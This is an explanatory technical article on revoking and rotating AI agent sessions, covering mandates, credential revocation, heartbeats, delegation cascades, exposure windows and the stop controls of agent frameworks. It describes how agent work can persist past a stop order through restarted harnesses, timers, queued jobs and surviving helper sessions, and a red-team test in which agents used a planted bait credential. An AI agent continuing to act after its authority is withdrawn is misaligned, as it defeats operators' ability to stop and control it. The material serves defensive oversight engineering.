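# Revoking running AI agent sessions and rotating them at task breakpoints

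## Sessions, credentials and mandates

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model decides what to do next and other programs carry out the decision, for example by querying a database, sending an email or paying a bill. Some agents work on one job for hours or days. The operator is the person with authority to start, pause and stop that work. Revocation is the withdrawal of an agent's authority before that authority was due to end. An operator may have to revoke authority while the agent is still using it, for instance because someone has stolen a password or the project has ended. Rotation is the planned replacement of a credential, or of a whole session with its credentials, while the job continues. Operators prefer to rotate at a breakpoint, a moment between pieces of work when no outside change is under way and the agent has saved what it needs to continue.

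Administrators have long used revocation and rotation in ordinary computing, by disabling accounts and changing keys. Both are more complicated for agents because a working agent involves a running program, a set of credentials, and a permission that somebody gave for a purpose. Any of these can end while the others continue.

### How a session works

A session is one continuous run of an agent, with its own working state and credentials. A controlling program, the harness, sends the model the task and descriptions of the tools it may use. The model returns a structured request, such as the name of a payment tool with a payee and an amount. The harness passes the request to the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model's output indicates that the work is finished or something else stops it.

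An agent's effects matter most for revocation. An effect is a change the agent makes outside itself, such as a payment, an email or a database write. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) take the single tool call as their unit of analysis because that is where a model's plan becomes an action other people can see. They argue that a model's decision to call a tool does not authorise the call, and that the surrounding system must still decide whether to allow it.

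It can do so at a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent that admits or refuses its requests to tools and services. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design still under construction, uses a proxy as the gateway and has the tools accept connections only from that proxy. Without that restriction, an agent that held a password could bypass the gateway by connecting to a tool directly.

A credential is anything a session presents to prove that it may act. In OAuth 2.0, the usual framework for giving one program limited access to another, a session presents a short-lived access token with each request. It may also hold a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens. Many agents lack such tokens. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secrets that work for whoever holds them.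 Disabling a shared key to stop one session also cuts off every other program that relies on it.

Some platforms keep credentials out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post on the company's hosted agent service, describes a proxy that calls outside services for the agent. The proxy receives a token tied to the session and fetches the real credentials from a vault, so the harness never has access to them.

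The same service stores the history of each run in a log outside the harness (Anthropic calls this log a "session"). If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Customers want this because it keeps them from losing work, but it also means that work can continue long after the operator has stopped watching, and that killing the harness may only interrupt it. Status displays only partly help an operator tell whether work has stopped. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Session operations* lists the status "rescheduling" for a session that has hit a temporary error and is retrying automatically. It also warns that an "idle" session may still have a workflow open.

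### Process, credential, mandate

A mandate is a recorded grant of authority for a stated purpose, with limits and an end, under which one or more sessions run. An operator therefore has to check separately whether the process is running, whether the credential is valid and whether the mandate is still in force, because it is easy to mistake one answer for another.

If the harness crashes on a service like Anthropic's, no process runs for a while. But the credentials are still valid, the mandate is still in force, and a replacement harness will pick up the work within minutes, so an operator can't infer from the crashed process that the agent has stopped.

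An access token can expire in the middle of work that the operator still wants done. The process is still running and the mandate is still in force, but the next request fails until the session obtains a new token. A refusal alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone has withdrawn anything. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a draft protocol for agents' access to services, has separate error codes for an expired token and a terminated "mission", its term for the mandate, so that software can tell the two apart.

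The danger arises when an agent's mandate has ended but its session and credentials still work. McGuinness's essay *From Passports to Power of Attorney* describes a coding agent whose team asked it to watch a proposed code change and report when a colleague merged it. The colleague merges it at 2:00 in the afternoon, but the agent's token is valid until 2:00 the next morning, and the agent keeps reading the private repository for those twelve hours. This triggers no alarm, because every request carries a valid token and falls within the agent's permissions. The access logs show no problem afterwards either, because they don't record what the job was or when it was meant to end.

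McGuinness argues that shorter tokens don't solve this, because the session can keep refreshing a 15-minute token after the job ends. He also considers combining existing tools, with a declared purpose when the token is issued, short lifetimes, revocation signals between services and a policy check on each request. He thinks each of these helps, but none of them records that the job is over, so services can't signal it or check for it. *Agents Don't Need Your Passport, They Need Your Authority*, from the same series, gives the missing question as "Should this execution still be running?" The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* likewise places the failure at the moment of action, when authority that was valid at issue may have lapsed.

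Short tokens can limit how long an agent carries on after its mandate has ended, provided the issuer checks the state of the mandate before issuing or refreshing each token. McGuinness's later work, *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (2026), requires that check. This weakens the case against short tokens, because the problem lies in renewing them without checking the mandate.

### What a mandate contains

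McGuinness calls his version an execution mandate and compares it to a power of attorney, which lets one person act for another within stated bounds. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) describes a design in which a human approver signs a mandate with a passkey, a hardware-protected key used to log in without a password. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. The contents of the two mandates only partly overlap.

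| What the mandate records | *From Passports to Power of Attorney* | Ganesan |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted it | The principal, a named human | The approver, through a passkey signature |
| Who holds it | A specific agent instance | The agent's key, with a minimum level of protection for keys |
| Why it exists | A stated purpose | No separate entry |
| What it covers | Resources, actions and constraints | Permitted services and actions |
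| What must hold during the work | Conditions checked at each action | Fresh human approval for listed actions |
| When it ends | A date, or an event such as completion of the job | An expiry date |
| Whether the agent may delegate | Rules for narrower child mandates, and the chain back to the human grant | Whether the agent may delegate at all |

McGuinness illustrates his list with an agent that has to find a backup logistics supplier. The agent may search a supplier portal, view profiles and begin onboarding a supplier on pre-approved terms. Before each action, a check confirms that the emergency procurement programme is still active and that the person who granted the mandate has no conflict of interest with the supplier. If the programme is no longer active, the work stops and someone is notified. A conflict of interest also stops the work, and the matter goes to a human. The mandate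 ends on a fixed date, or earlier if the onboarding is complete or the company cancels the programme.

The conditions exist because circumstances can change even when no one changes the agent. In another of McGuinness's cases, an analyst assigns an agent to audit the team's travel expenses and then becomes a required approver for one of the reports under audit. The token is still valid and the audit is unfinished, but the agent is now checking a report that its own principal must approve.

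Ganesan's mandate has no equivalent of the purpose or the closing event. With this mandate alone, the agent in the merge case would have kept its authority until the expiry date or until somebody revoked it. The mandate's strengths are proof and enforcement. The passkey signature covers a hash of the mandate, a short fingerprint of its exact text, so any later change to the terms can be detected. A separate program holds the agent's keys and checks the mandate before signing anything for the agent.

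Two of McGuinness's requirements matter in any version. The agent must be unable to amend its own mandate. The mandate and the token must also refer to each other in a cryptographically verifiable way, or an agent could present a valid mandate with an unrelated token. For payments, Racioppi usefully adds a quota, such as a ceiling on the total amount paid while the mandate lasts.

"Mandate" is only one of several names for this object, and no settled standard defines it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar record a delegation credential. McGuinness switched to "Mission" in his July 2026 draft, and Hardt uses the same word. Both texts are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols and that carry no endorsement from it. Records that share a name can also differ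 in content. Hardt requires only the agent's identity, the time of approval and a plain-text description. His mission may also list approved tools, but the protocol does not enforce the list. *Agent Authorization*, part of the AP2 protocol for payments by agents, uses "mandate" for something narrower. An "open" mandate sets constraints on a purchase, and the agent "closes" it by binding it to one transaction.

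### An illustrative case: paying supplier invoices

This example and its numbers are invented. A company's head of accounts, the operator, grants a mandate to pay approved supplier invoices. Three sessions run under this mandate.

| Session | Work | Mandates it serves |
|---|---|---|
| R | Matches invoices with orders | Invoice payment |
| P | Submits payments, two a minute | Invoice payment |
| L | Posts entries to the ledger | Invoice payment and month-end closing |

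Each session has a session credential, which lasts 60 minutes and identifies the session to the service that issues access tokens. Each access token lasts 15 minutes, long enough for P to submit 30 payments with it.

If the operator ends the invoice mandate, L loses its authority to post invoice payments but keeps its authority to work on the month-end closing, in the same process and possibly with the same credential. An instruction to "stop the agent" would leave unclear whether L should keep running.

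### Pausing, cancelling, revoking, expiring and rotating

Pausing P places a reversible hold on it until the operator decides what to do. Cancelling ends a particular piece of work, such as the afternoon's batch of payments, but leaves the mandate in force, and another session may take up the batch. Revoking withdraws the mandate, or a credential under it, before its planned end. A mandate or credential expires when it reaches an end fixed in advance, without anyone having to decide at the time. Rotating replaces P or P's credentials and leaves the mandate unchanged.

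Not every published design offers all of these. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an agent's registered identity have a suspended state distinct from retirement. In McGuinness's draft, a mandate is active, revoked or expired, and suspension is an optional extension. Hardt allows only "active" and "terminated", and a terminated mission can never be reactivated, so anyone who wants to continue the work has to propose a new mission. An operator using Hardt's protocol who wants to pause P for ten minutes while someone checks a suspicious invoice would have to do so elsewhere, for instance at the gateway, because ending the mission would mean asking for approval again.

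## Revoking the sessions under a mandate

An operator who revokes a mandate has to find and stop everything that can still act under it. Nobody can reliably list all of that during an incident, so the operator needs to keep a register while the work is running. The register links each mandate to its sessions, their credentials, any child mandates, queued jobs and scheduled triggers.

A list of sessions alone would miss many of the places where an agent's authority can persist. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) call anything that can hold, pass on or exercise authority a "carrier". Besides sessions and credentials, their carriers include timers, retry records, reservations at an outside service, and webhooks. A webhook is an address that another system calls when something happens, and the call can set an agent working again.

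In the invoice case, suppose session R has assigned a helper session, D, to chase missing delivery notes under a child mandate. The register entry for the invoice mandate might then look like this.

| Kind of entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Sessions | R, P and L; also D, under the child mandate |
| Credentials | One session credential for each session, and the access tokens issued against it |
| Child mandates | Chasing delivery notes (from R to D) |
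| Queued jobs | Payments that P has lodged with the payment service for 17:00 |
| Scheduled triggers | A timer that starts a new payment session at 8:00 each morning |
| Other mandates involved | Month-end closing, which L also serves |

Revocation will miss any session that is not on the register. AWS's *Stop a running session*, a documentation page for Amazon's hosted agent service, advises developers to track active sessions, and its sample clean-up code stops only the sessions that the same program has recorded. A session started another way would keep running. The operator can prevent this by having the service that issues credentials refuse them to any session that is not on the register.

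### One credential for each session

If R, P and L shared an API key, the operator would have to stop all three at once. With separate credentials, the operator can stop P while R keeps matching invoices.

*Optional Traps* (2026) tested this with a team of AI agents attacking a gateway. Each agent carried its own signed identity, and the gateway's defenders had planted a fake credential as bait. The gateway revoked three agents when they first used the fake credential, 39 to 59 seconds after it was served. It refused all 58 of their later requests, while the other agents kept their access. In another run, the same rule caught a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one instead. Separate identities therefore also limit the damage from a mistaken revocation.

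*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) proposes giving every agent instance a new identity when it starts. The identity encodes the program that created the instance, the task it serves and the specific instance, and no later instance reuses it. Because each credential contains these details, a gateway can refuse one session or a whole task without a separate lookup.

### Delegation with and without a central record

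When R delegates to D, the operator's later options for revocation depend on who recorded the delegation. With online delegation, R asks a central service to issue the child mandate. The service checks that the parent mandate permits delegation and that the child's permissions are narrower than R's and end no later. It then stores the link between parent and child. When the operator revokes the parent, the service can follow these links and revoke every mandate below it, which is called a cascade. The Internet-Draft *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026) requires the service to revoke the parent and all its descendants in a single step, so the operator doesn't have to list them.

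Offline delegation needs no such request. Token formats such as macaroons and Biscuit let R add restrictions to its own token and hand the result straight to D. This is fast, it works when the central service is unreachable, and D still cannot get more authority than R had. Revoking R's token also stops D if every service looks up the original token before accepting one derived from it. If a service checks only the signature and the expiry time, D can keep using that service until its token expires. Either way, the operator can't cut off D alone, because the register has no record of D.

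*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, lists agents delegating to further agents as an open problem. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) quotes the white paper's description of revoking offline chains as "largely unsolved". For a mandate to pay money, central recording is worth the extra request.

### What the operator can revoke

Artis proposes four levels of revocation: a single token, all of an agent's tokens, all the tokens for a task, and all the tokens in a delegation chain. These levels correspond closely to the entries in the register.

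| Level | In the invoice case | What can still act |
|---|---|---|
| One token | P's current access token | P, which can use its session credential to get another |
| One session | P's session credential and every token issued against it | R, L and D, and any new payment session that starts under the mandate |
| One mandate | The invoice mandate | D, under its child mandate; L, on month-end closing |
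| A delegation tree | The invoice mandate and the child mandate | L, on month-end closing |

Revoking one token does little to stop a session that can renew it. If P is faulty but the company still wants its invoices paid, revoking that one session is enough. If the company wants to end the payments, the operator has to revoke the mandate, because otherwise the 8:00 timer will start a replacement for P.

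Sato lets an operator choose between revoking one mandate and revoking its whole tree. If the operator revoked only the parent mandate, D would keep asking suppliers for delivery notes on invoices that nobody will pay. When someone may have stolen the mandate or its credentials, the draft requires revoking the whole tree, because the thief could have created child mandates too.

Artis sets a target of under 30 seconds for a revocation at any level to take effect. Sato also sets 30 seconds as the normal limit for a cascade within one network region, in a design that treats a session as unresponsive and revokes it if it hasn't acknowledged the message by then. Neither reports measurements from a running system, so an operator should treat the figure as a target to test against.

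### The order of the steps

Suppose that the head of accounts revokes the invoice mandate and its child mandate at 14:00. The steps should go in this order:

1. **Stop issuing credentials.** The issuing service marks both mandates as revoked and refuses all new tokens, renewals and child mandates under them. If the operator began with P's access token instead, P could replace it within seconds.
2. **Make the gateways refuse.** Each gateway receives the identifiers of the revoked mandates and turns away requests under them, even when the token's signature and expiry time are in order. A fence at the commit point can catch payments that have already passed the gateway.
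3. **Revoke the refresh tokens and access tokens.** This includes the session credentials. It protects services that accept the tokens directly, without a gateway in front of them.
4. **Cancel tasks and queued jobs.** The operator withdraws the 17:00 payments and deletes the 8:00 timer, bearing in mind that many systems treat cancellation as a request.
5. **End the processes.** R, P and D can now stop. L needs separate treatment, because it has other work to do.
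6. **Record the revocation.** The entry names the person who ordered it, the reason, and the mandates and sessions affected, with the time of each step.

The first three steps can all be sent within a second, but they may take effect at different speeds, and their order determines what happens when one is slow. Zhu and Wang also begin by retiring the authority in a central ledger, and only then have each outside service refuse it. In Sato's draft, the mandate is withdrawn unconditionally, before any decision about the running sessions. The draft also records each cascade in one log entry, so that a reader can trace every stopped session to a single human decision.

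### Why ending the process comes late

Ending an agent's process may leave its credentials and queued jobs active, so the operator has to deal with those separately. Many platforms offer a single command to end the process. On Amazon's service, this is StopRuntimeSession, and the caller needs permission to use it, the address of the agent's runtime and the session's identifier. The command ends the session immediately and cuts off any response it was streaming. AWS presents it as a way to release resources and clear away stalled or orphaned sessions, and its description doesn't mention credentials or queued jobs. The command returns the same error for an unknown session as for one that has already ended, so a mistyped identifier can look like success.

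If the operator ended P first and did nothing else, the 8:00 timer would start another payment session the next morning. The mandate would still be in force, so the issuing service would give the new session valid credentials. On a platform that replaces crashed harnesses, the work could resume much sooner.

Helper sessions are a more immediate problem. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) ran five worker agents under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to others, and then killed the orchestrator. The workers, which held ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, made another 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds measured, and their tokens would have worked for almost an hour more. In the invoice case, D could likewise keep writing to suppliers after R had gone.

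Work can also survive with no session running. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has placed a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside service. The operator cancels the task and gets a success response, revokes the agent's token, and sees the process exit. A remote worker then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a completed action. The operator's three observations were correct, but none concerned the queue. The 17:00 payments are in the same position.

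A process may also hold the only list of jobs it has started but not yet registered, so killing it early can destroy the information that the fourth step needs. Killing a process first may still be justified if the operator cannot reach the gateways or the issuing service, because this at least stops that process from making new requests. The operator must complete the other steps as soon as the connection returns.

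### OAuth token revocation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, defines the standard way to cancel a token. A program sends the token to a dedicated address at the authorisation server, the service that issued it. The server must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If it can revoke both, it should also invalidate a grant's access tokens when it revokes that grant's refresh token.

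Some access tokens are only reference numbers, which each service has to look up with the authorisation server. Once the server deletes the record, the next lookup fails. Other tokens are self-contained. They carry their own permissions, expiry time and signature, so a service can accept one without contacting the server. Revoking such a token changes a record that the service never reads. The standard lets each system decide whether to notify its services of the revocation or keep its tokens short-lived.

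Live services differ in which tokens they can revoke. According to the email service Resend's *Revoke Token*, revoking a refresh token stops every token under the grant, although a client cannot revoke a single access token. The printing service ezeep cannot revoke access tokens. Its *Token Revocation* instructs the client to stop using its access token once the refresh token is revoked, but the access token may keep working for up to an hour. An operator revoking a misbehaving agent can't count on the agent to follow that instruction.

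Under RFC 7009, the server also checks that the token belongs to the client making the request, so the head of accounts could not cancel P's token through this route from an unrelated program. The operator needs either software that holds the client's own login or an administrative control on the authorisation server. The server returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was never valid, so the code does not confirm that a valid token was revoked.

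### Revoking everything that belongs to a user

In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) drafted a way for an outside party, such as a security tool, to ask an authorisation server to revoke all of one user's tokens. The request names the user, so the caller doesn't need copies of the tokens. The server must revoke every refresh token and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. Revoking access tokens is optional because self-contained tokens are hard to revoke.

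This would be too broad for the invoice mandate. If the sessions act under the head of accounts' own login, the request would also log out the head of accounts and interrupt L's closing work. It suits a stolen user account better than a finished job. The server's success code also means only that revocation has begun, although the draft allows an optional message when it is complete. The draft Parecki submitted expired in August 2026, so an operator should check whether a given server offers anything like it.

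### Messages between services

The issuing service also needs a way to tell gateways that a token or mandate has ended, which the Shared Signals Framework provides. A transmitter, such as the issuing service, sends signed notices of security events to receivers, such as the systems that control the gateways. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines event types for changes in access and covers "human or robotic users" as well as devices, sessions and applications. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that the OpenID Foundation has approved the framework and CAEP as final specifications. The foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for products that exchange notices of revoked sessions and changed credentials.

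Sato adds agent-specific fields to the notice that a session has been revoked. They include the reason, the mandate's position in the delegation tree, and whether the session had reached a breakpoint or taken any irreversible action. These fields would help an operator decide what to do next, but the proposal is only an individual draft.

These messages can cut off a self-contained token long before it expires if they arrive and the gateways act on them. Neither is certain. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) found in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that gateways could keep admitting calls after a receiver had acknowledged and stored the message.

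An operator can have the gateway look up the mandate before each of the most consequential actions, rather than rely on messages. P would need only two lookups a minute. R may read hundreds of invoices in a minute, and it is reasonable to assume for reads that the mandate is in force until a notice arrives. If the lookup fails, the gateway should refuse the payment.

### Expiry and heartbeats

Token expiry works even when every message fails. Artis recommends tokens that last five minutes and can be renewed only a limited number of times. He gives the example of 100 agents that each finish a two-minute task 1,000 times a day using 15-minute tokens. Each token outlives its task by 13 minutes, which gives thieves more than 21,600 token-hours a day to exploit. But South points out that long tasks outlast their first access token and need a secure way to renew it, and that shorter tokens make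 the work depend more often on the issuing service being available.

Deochake replaces most of those renewals with heartbeats. A parent, which may be an agent or the operator's control service, signs a small message at regular intervals and sends it to its child sessions. Whenever a child contacts a service, it must present a recent heartbeat and its own signature. The service can check the heartbeat using only its own clock and the parent's public key, which it already holds. To revoke the children, the operator stops the parent's heartbeats, so no revocation message has to reach the children or the services.

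The longest time for which a child can continue is

*W* ≤ *A* + *h* + *e*,

where *A* is the greatest age at which services accept a heartbeat, *h* is the interval between heartbeats and *e* is the clock error. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, a heartbeat every 10 seconds and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2. When he repeated the test with five workers, using shorter settings that gave a limit of 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in the 11.9 seconds after he killed the orchestrator, and then none.

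The method depends on accurate clocks and a secure signing key. If a service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the limit rises from 40 seconds to 70. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can forge heartbeats, and the operator must then send the services a message to stop trusting that key, although heartbeats were meant to remove the need for such messages. Lost heartbeats can also lock out legitimate sessions. In Deochake's simulation, 0.15% of legitimate attempts failed when the network dropped a tenth of all heartbeats.

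Stopping one child while its siblings keep running is less secure than stopping them all. In Deochake's design, the parent stops a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats. But all the children use the same heartbeat, and the design lets them forward it to one another, so the excluded child could get a fresh one from a sibling. To stop P alone, the operator should also have the gateways refuse P's own credential.

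### Session L and its second mandate

Killing L would interrupt the month-end closing, which nobody has called off, but leaving it unchanged would let it keep posting invoice payments with its existing credential. Zhu and Wang describe both errors for a worker with two sources of authority, and warn that leaving the worker unchanged can "launder" the revoked authority through a session that looks legitimate.

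Whether L should survive at all is a question about the delegation graph. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw each agent as a point and each delegation as an arrow, and have the operator revoke an arrow instead of an agent. The agents that should lose their authority are those that some trusted source could reach before the arrow disappeared and that none can reach afterwards:

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

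where *G* is the graph, *e* is the revoked arrow and the backslash means "without". L is still reachable through the closing mandate, so it stays. A cascade that simply stops everything below the revoked arrow would stop L too.

Liu and colleagues compared these rules by replaying workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In 320 of the revocations, a shared agent had another source of authority. Their rule kept the agent every time, and the simple cascade always cut it off. A cascade confined to one organisation's records missed agents in all 880 cases where some of those that should have lost authority belonged to another organisation. If D ran on a supplier's platform, the operator would miss it by searching only the company's own register. The workflows were designed for the test, so these counts show how each rule behaves but not how often real agents share mandates.

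The graph shows that L may continue, but it doesn't change L's credential or determine which of its tasks remain authorised. Zhu and Wang address this by recording, for each piece of authority, the smallest sets of mandates sufficient to support it. If *I* is the invoice mandate and *C* is the mandate for month-end closing, L's work might look like this.

| L's task | Sufficient mandates | After *I* ends |
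|---|---|---|
| Post an invoice payment | {*I*} | Stops |
| Post a closing entry | {*C*} | Continues |
| Read the ledger | {*I*} or {*C*} | Continues under *C* alone |
| Change an invoice entry during closing | {*I*, *C*} together | Stops |

The last task shows a limit of the graph rule, under which any one surviving source of authority is enough. Liu and colleagues say that work needing joint approval requires a different rule.

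Reading the ledger needs re-binding. L may have been doing it under the invoice mandate, and its credential has to change even though the task continues. The issuing service first checks that the closing mandate is still in force and sufficient by itself. It then issues L a credential that names only that mandate and revokes the old credential in the same transaction. If the two changes happened separately, L would briefly either be unable to work or hold both credentials. The operator also cancels the invoice postings in L's queue, and the register removes the link between L and the invoice mandate.

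This is easier if L has held a separate credential for each mandate from the start. The operator can then revoke one credential without affecting the other, and the gateway can identify which mandate each request relies on.

If the operator ends both mandates together, the system has to calculate the result for both at once. If it calculates each revocation separately, L appears to have another source of authority each time and so survives both. In random graphs with many shared agents, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of sampled cases. This problem is particularly likely when an operator shuts down several mandates in an emergency.

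### How many actions can still get through

Even a well-ordered revocation takes time, and the session can keep acting until the gateways refuse it or its token expires. This interval is the exposure window. If the issuing service has already stopped renewing tokens, the number of further actions is at most

rate of action × the shorter of (remaining token life, message delay).

Suppose that P's access token has 12 minutes left when the operator revokes the mandate. If no notice of the revocation reaches the gateways, up to 24 more payments can pass at P's rate of two a minute. If the notice reaches them within 5 seconds, at most one can pass, because P's payments are 30 seconds apart.

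Parakhin derived the same kind of limits and tested them in a simulation with much faster agents. At 100 actions per time step, a token with 60 steps left allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions, while a revocation message that took 5 steps to arrive allowed 500. A delay that hardly matters with a human user can therefore be serious with an agent, because the agent acts much more often.

Liu and colleagues suggest a larger allowance, the token's full life plus the message delay. The extra time accounts for renewal. If news of the revocation takes a minute to reach the issuing service, P could obtain a new 15-minute token just before it arrives. P would then have 16 minutes in all, enough for 32 payments. Stopping the issue of credentials first allows the operator to use the smaller figure.

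P normally makes two payments a minute, but a faulty or hijacked session might go faster. The operator should therefore use the highest rate the gateway permits and add up the results for every session that can make payments. The count does not include payments already queued for 17:00.

Parakhin recommends limiting a token by number of actions as well as by time. Once the session has used those actions, it has to return to the issuing service, which does not renew the token if the mandate has ended. This caps the number of actions an agent can take after revocation, however fast it works. In his simulation, tokens good for 50 actions allowed exactly 50 after revocation.

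| Arrangement for P | Calculation | Further payments |
|---|---|---|
| No message reaches the gateways; 12 minutes of token life left | 2 × 12 | Up to 24 |
| Gateways learn within 5 seconds | One payment every 30 seconds | At most 1 |
| Heartbeats with a 40-second limit | One payment every 30 seconds | At most 2 |
| Issuing service learns a minute late; P renews just before | 2 × (1 + 15) | Up to 32 |
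| Token good for 10 payments, 6 already made | 10 − 6 | At most 4 |

If the number of payments is limited, P has to contact the issuing service one extra time every five minutes when working at its normal speed. The gateway has to keep the count because a faulty session might not. If P can reach the payment service through several gateways, they need to share one count.

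## Actions already under way when a session is stopped

When the gateway starts refusing P's requests, a payment that P requested a few seconds earlier may already be on its way to the bank. The operator may still be able to stop it, depending on how far it has got.

### The stages of a payment

Suppose P pays invoice 318 by sending a request through the gateway to the company's payment service, which passes the instruction to the bank. The head of accounts revokes the invoice mandate at 14:00.

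| Stage at 14:00 | What has happened | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The model has chosen the payee and amount, but P has sent nothing | Prevent the payment, because the gateway will refuse the request |
| Submitted | The payment service has the request but has not passed it on | Prevent the payment with a fence at the payment service |
| Accepted by the bank | The bank has the instruction but has not sent the money | Ask the bank to cancel; revoking P's credentials does not affect the instruction |
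| Committed | The bank has sent the money, but P has not heard back | Ask for the money back, which is a new transaction |
| Confirmed | P has received the bank's confirmation | Ask for the money back, with a record of what to recover |

The commit point is the moment after which nobody can stop an action from taking effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop controls in agent frameworks, places it where a tool can no longer take the action back by itself, for example when it hands over an email for delivery. The table applies to a bank that lets the company withdraw an accepted instruction until the money leaves. If the bank doesn't allow that, the commit point is when it accepts the instruction, and the payment service is the last place where the operator can intervene. An operator should find out which rule applies before an agent makes its first payment.

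A fence is a rule at the commit point that blocks every later effect under the revoked authority. The company can't install one inside the bank, so it would put the fence in its own payment service, which would pass on nothing under the invoice mandate after 14:00. The fence would block a request that left P at 13:59:59 and arrived two seconds later, as well as the payments scheduled for 17:00. It would also stop queued jobs that nobody had listed, which cancelling jobs one by one would miss. If several services can commit effects, each needs its own fence, and the operator has to confirm that all of them are working.

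Some payments commit in two steps. With a card, an authorisation reserves the money and a capture takes it. Khan recommends treating each step as a separate effect with its own approval. If the operator blocks the capture after the authorisation has gone through, the reservation remains until someone releases it.

If the operator ends P between commitment and confirmation, the company has paid invoice 318 but P's records don't show it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a lost acknowledgement leaves delivery uncertain, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. A replacement session that finds no record of the payment might well pay the invoice again. To avoid this, the operator needs to be able to check with the bank whether the payment went through, using a read-only credential that doesn't depend on the revoked mandate.

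### Cancellation as a request

The operator can also ask the service doing the work to stop. Two widely used agent protocols define cancellation as cooperative, meaning the service decides whether and when to comply.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which agents call tools. *Cancellation* (2026), part of the MCP specification released on 28 July, sets out how the client, the program that made a request, can cancel it. The client sends a notice with the request's identifier, and the server should then stop, free its resources and send no response. The server may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished, or can't cancel that kind of work. Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. Killing P therefore cancels its open HTTP requests, but the payment service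 may no longer be able to stop.

Under these rules, a cancellation can fail to stop a payment and also hide its result. The server shouldn't respond to a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives anyway. If the payment went through just before the cancellation notice arrived, the confirmation may never reach the company's records. For payments, the gateway should log late responses even if the session ignores them.

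In the Model Context Protocol's official Ruby SDK, a cancellation doesn't stop a tool's code, so developers have to make long-running tools check for one periodically and exit early.

Longer jobs can use *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol. The server answers a tool call with a task identifier, and the client asks about progress later. Closing the connection no longer cancels the job, because the server has already answered the original call. The client must send a separate cancel request, which the server must acknowledge but need not act on. The task may still show "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may end as "completed". The extension lets the client delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancel request, but an operator who is stopping payments should keep the identifier and check the status until the task reaches a final state.

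The other protocol, A2A, lets one agent hand work to another, as R would if D ran on a supplier's platform. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that a server asked to cancel a task will try, "but success is not guaranteed". The task may have finished, or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. The server replies with the task's updated state, and repeating the request does no harm. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide to the version that became final in March, explains that trying to cancel a finished task returns a specific error. The calling agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan, so the head of accounts could learn that D's task had ended without learning which emails D had sent.

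A cancel request also applies only to the task it names, even if other agents have already used that task's output. If R has matched an invoice to a fraudulent bank account and P has read the match, cancelling R doesn't stop the payment. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in a smart-home service, where a planning agent had given a faulty schedule to an assistant that controlled a lamp. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, seven wrong lamp commands had typically taken effect, and 13 more were still preventable. Blocking the planner's output at that point stopped none of the 13. Across the paper's workflow tests, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions when the alert came, so almost none were in a queue where they could be cancelled.

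### Six frameworks and four failures

Many operators rely on the stop controls in an agent framework, the software library that supplies the harness. These controls pause a session for approval, cancel it, or limit how long it may run. Khan tested whether they work as an operator would expect:

- While a session waits for approval, no action that depends on the approval happens.
- A rejected action never happens.
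- When a session resumes, it doesn't repeat an action.
- Once the operator has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further action takes effect.

The frameworks don't formally promise any of this, but Khan argues that the names of the controls and their documentation imply it.

The tests used no language model, so a model's unpredictable choices couldn't affect the results. Each test ran a minimal workflow in the real framework, with ordinary functions in place of the agent's steps. A function wrote to a log at the moment a real tool would have committed its effect. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, and every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

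| Framework | Another action runs during an approval pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes |
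| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Not applicable; it asks for review only after the action | Not tested | Yes | Lands after the deadline, but before the caller learns of the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

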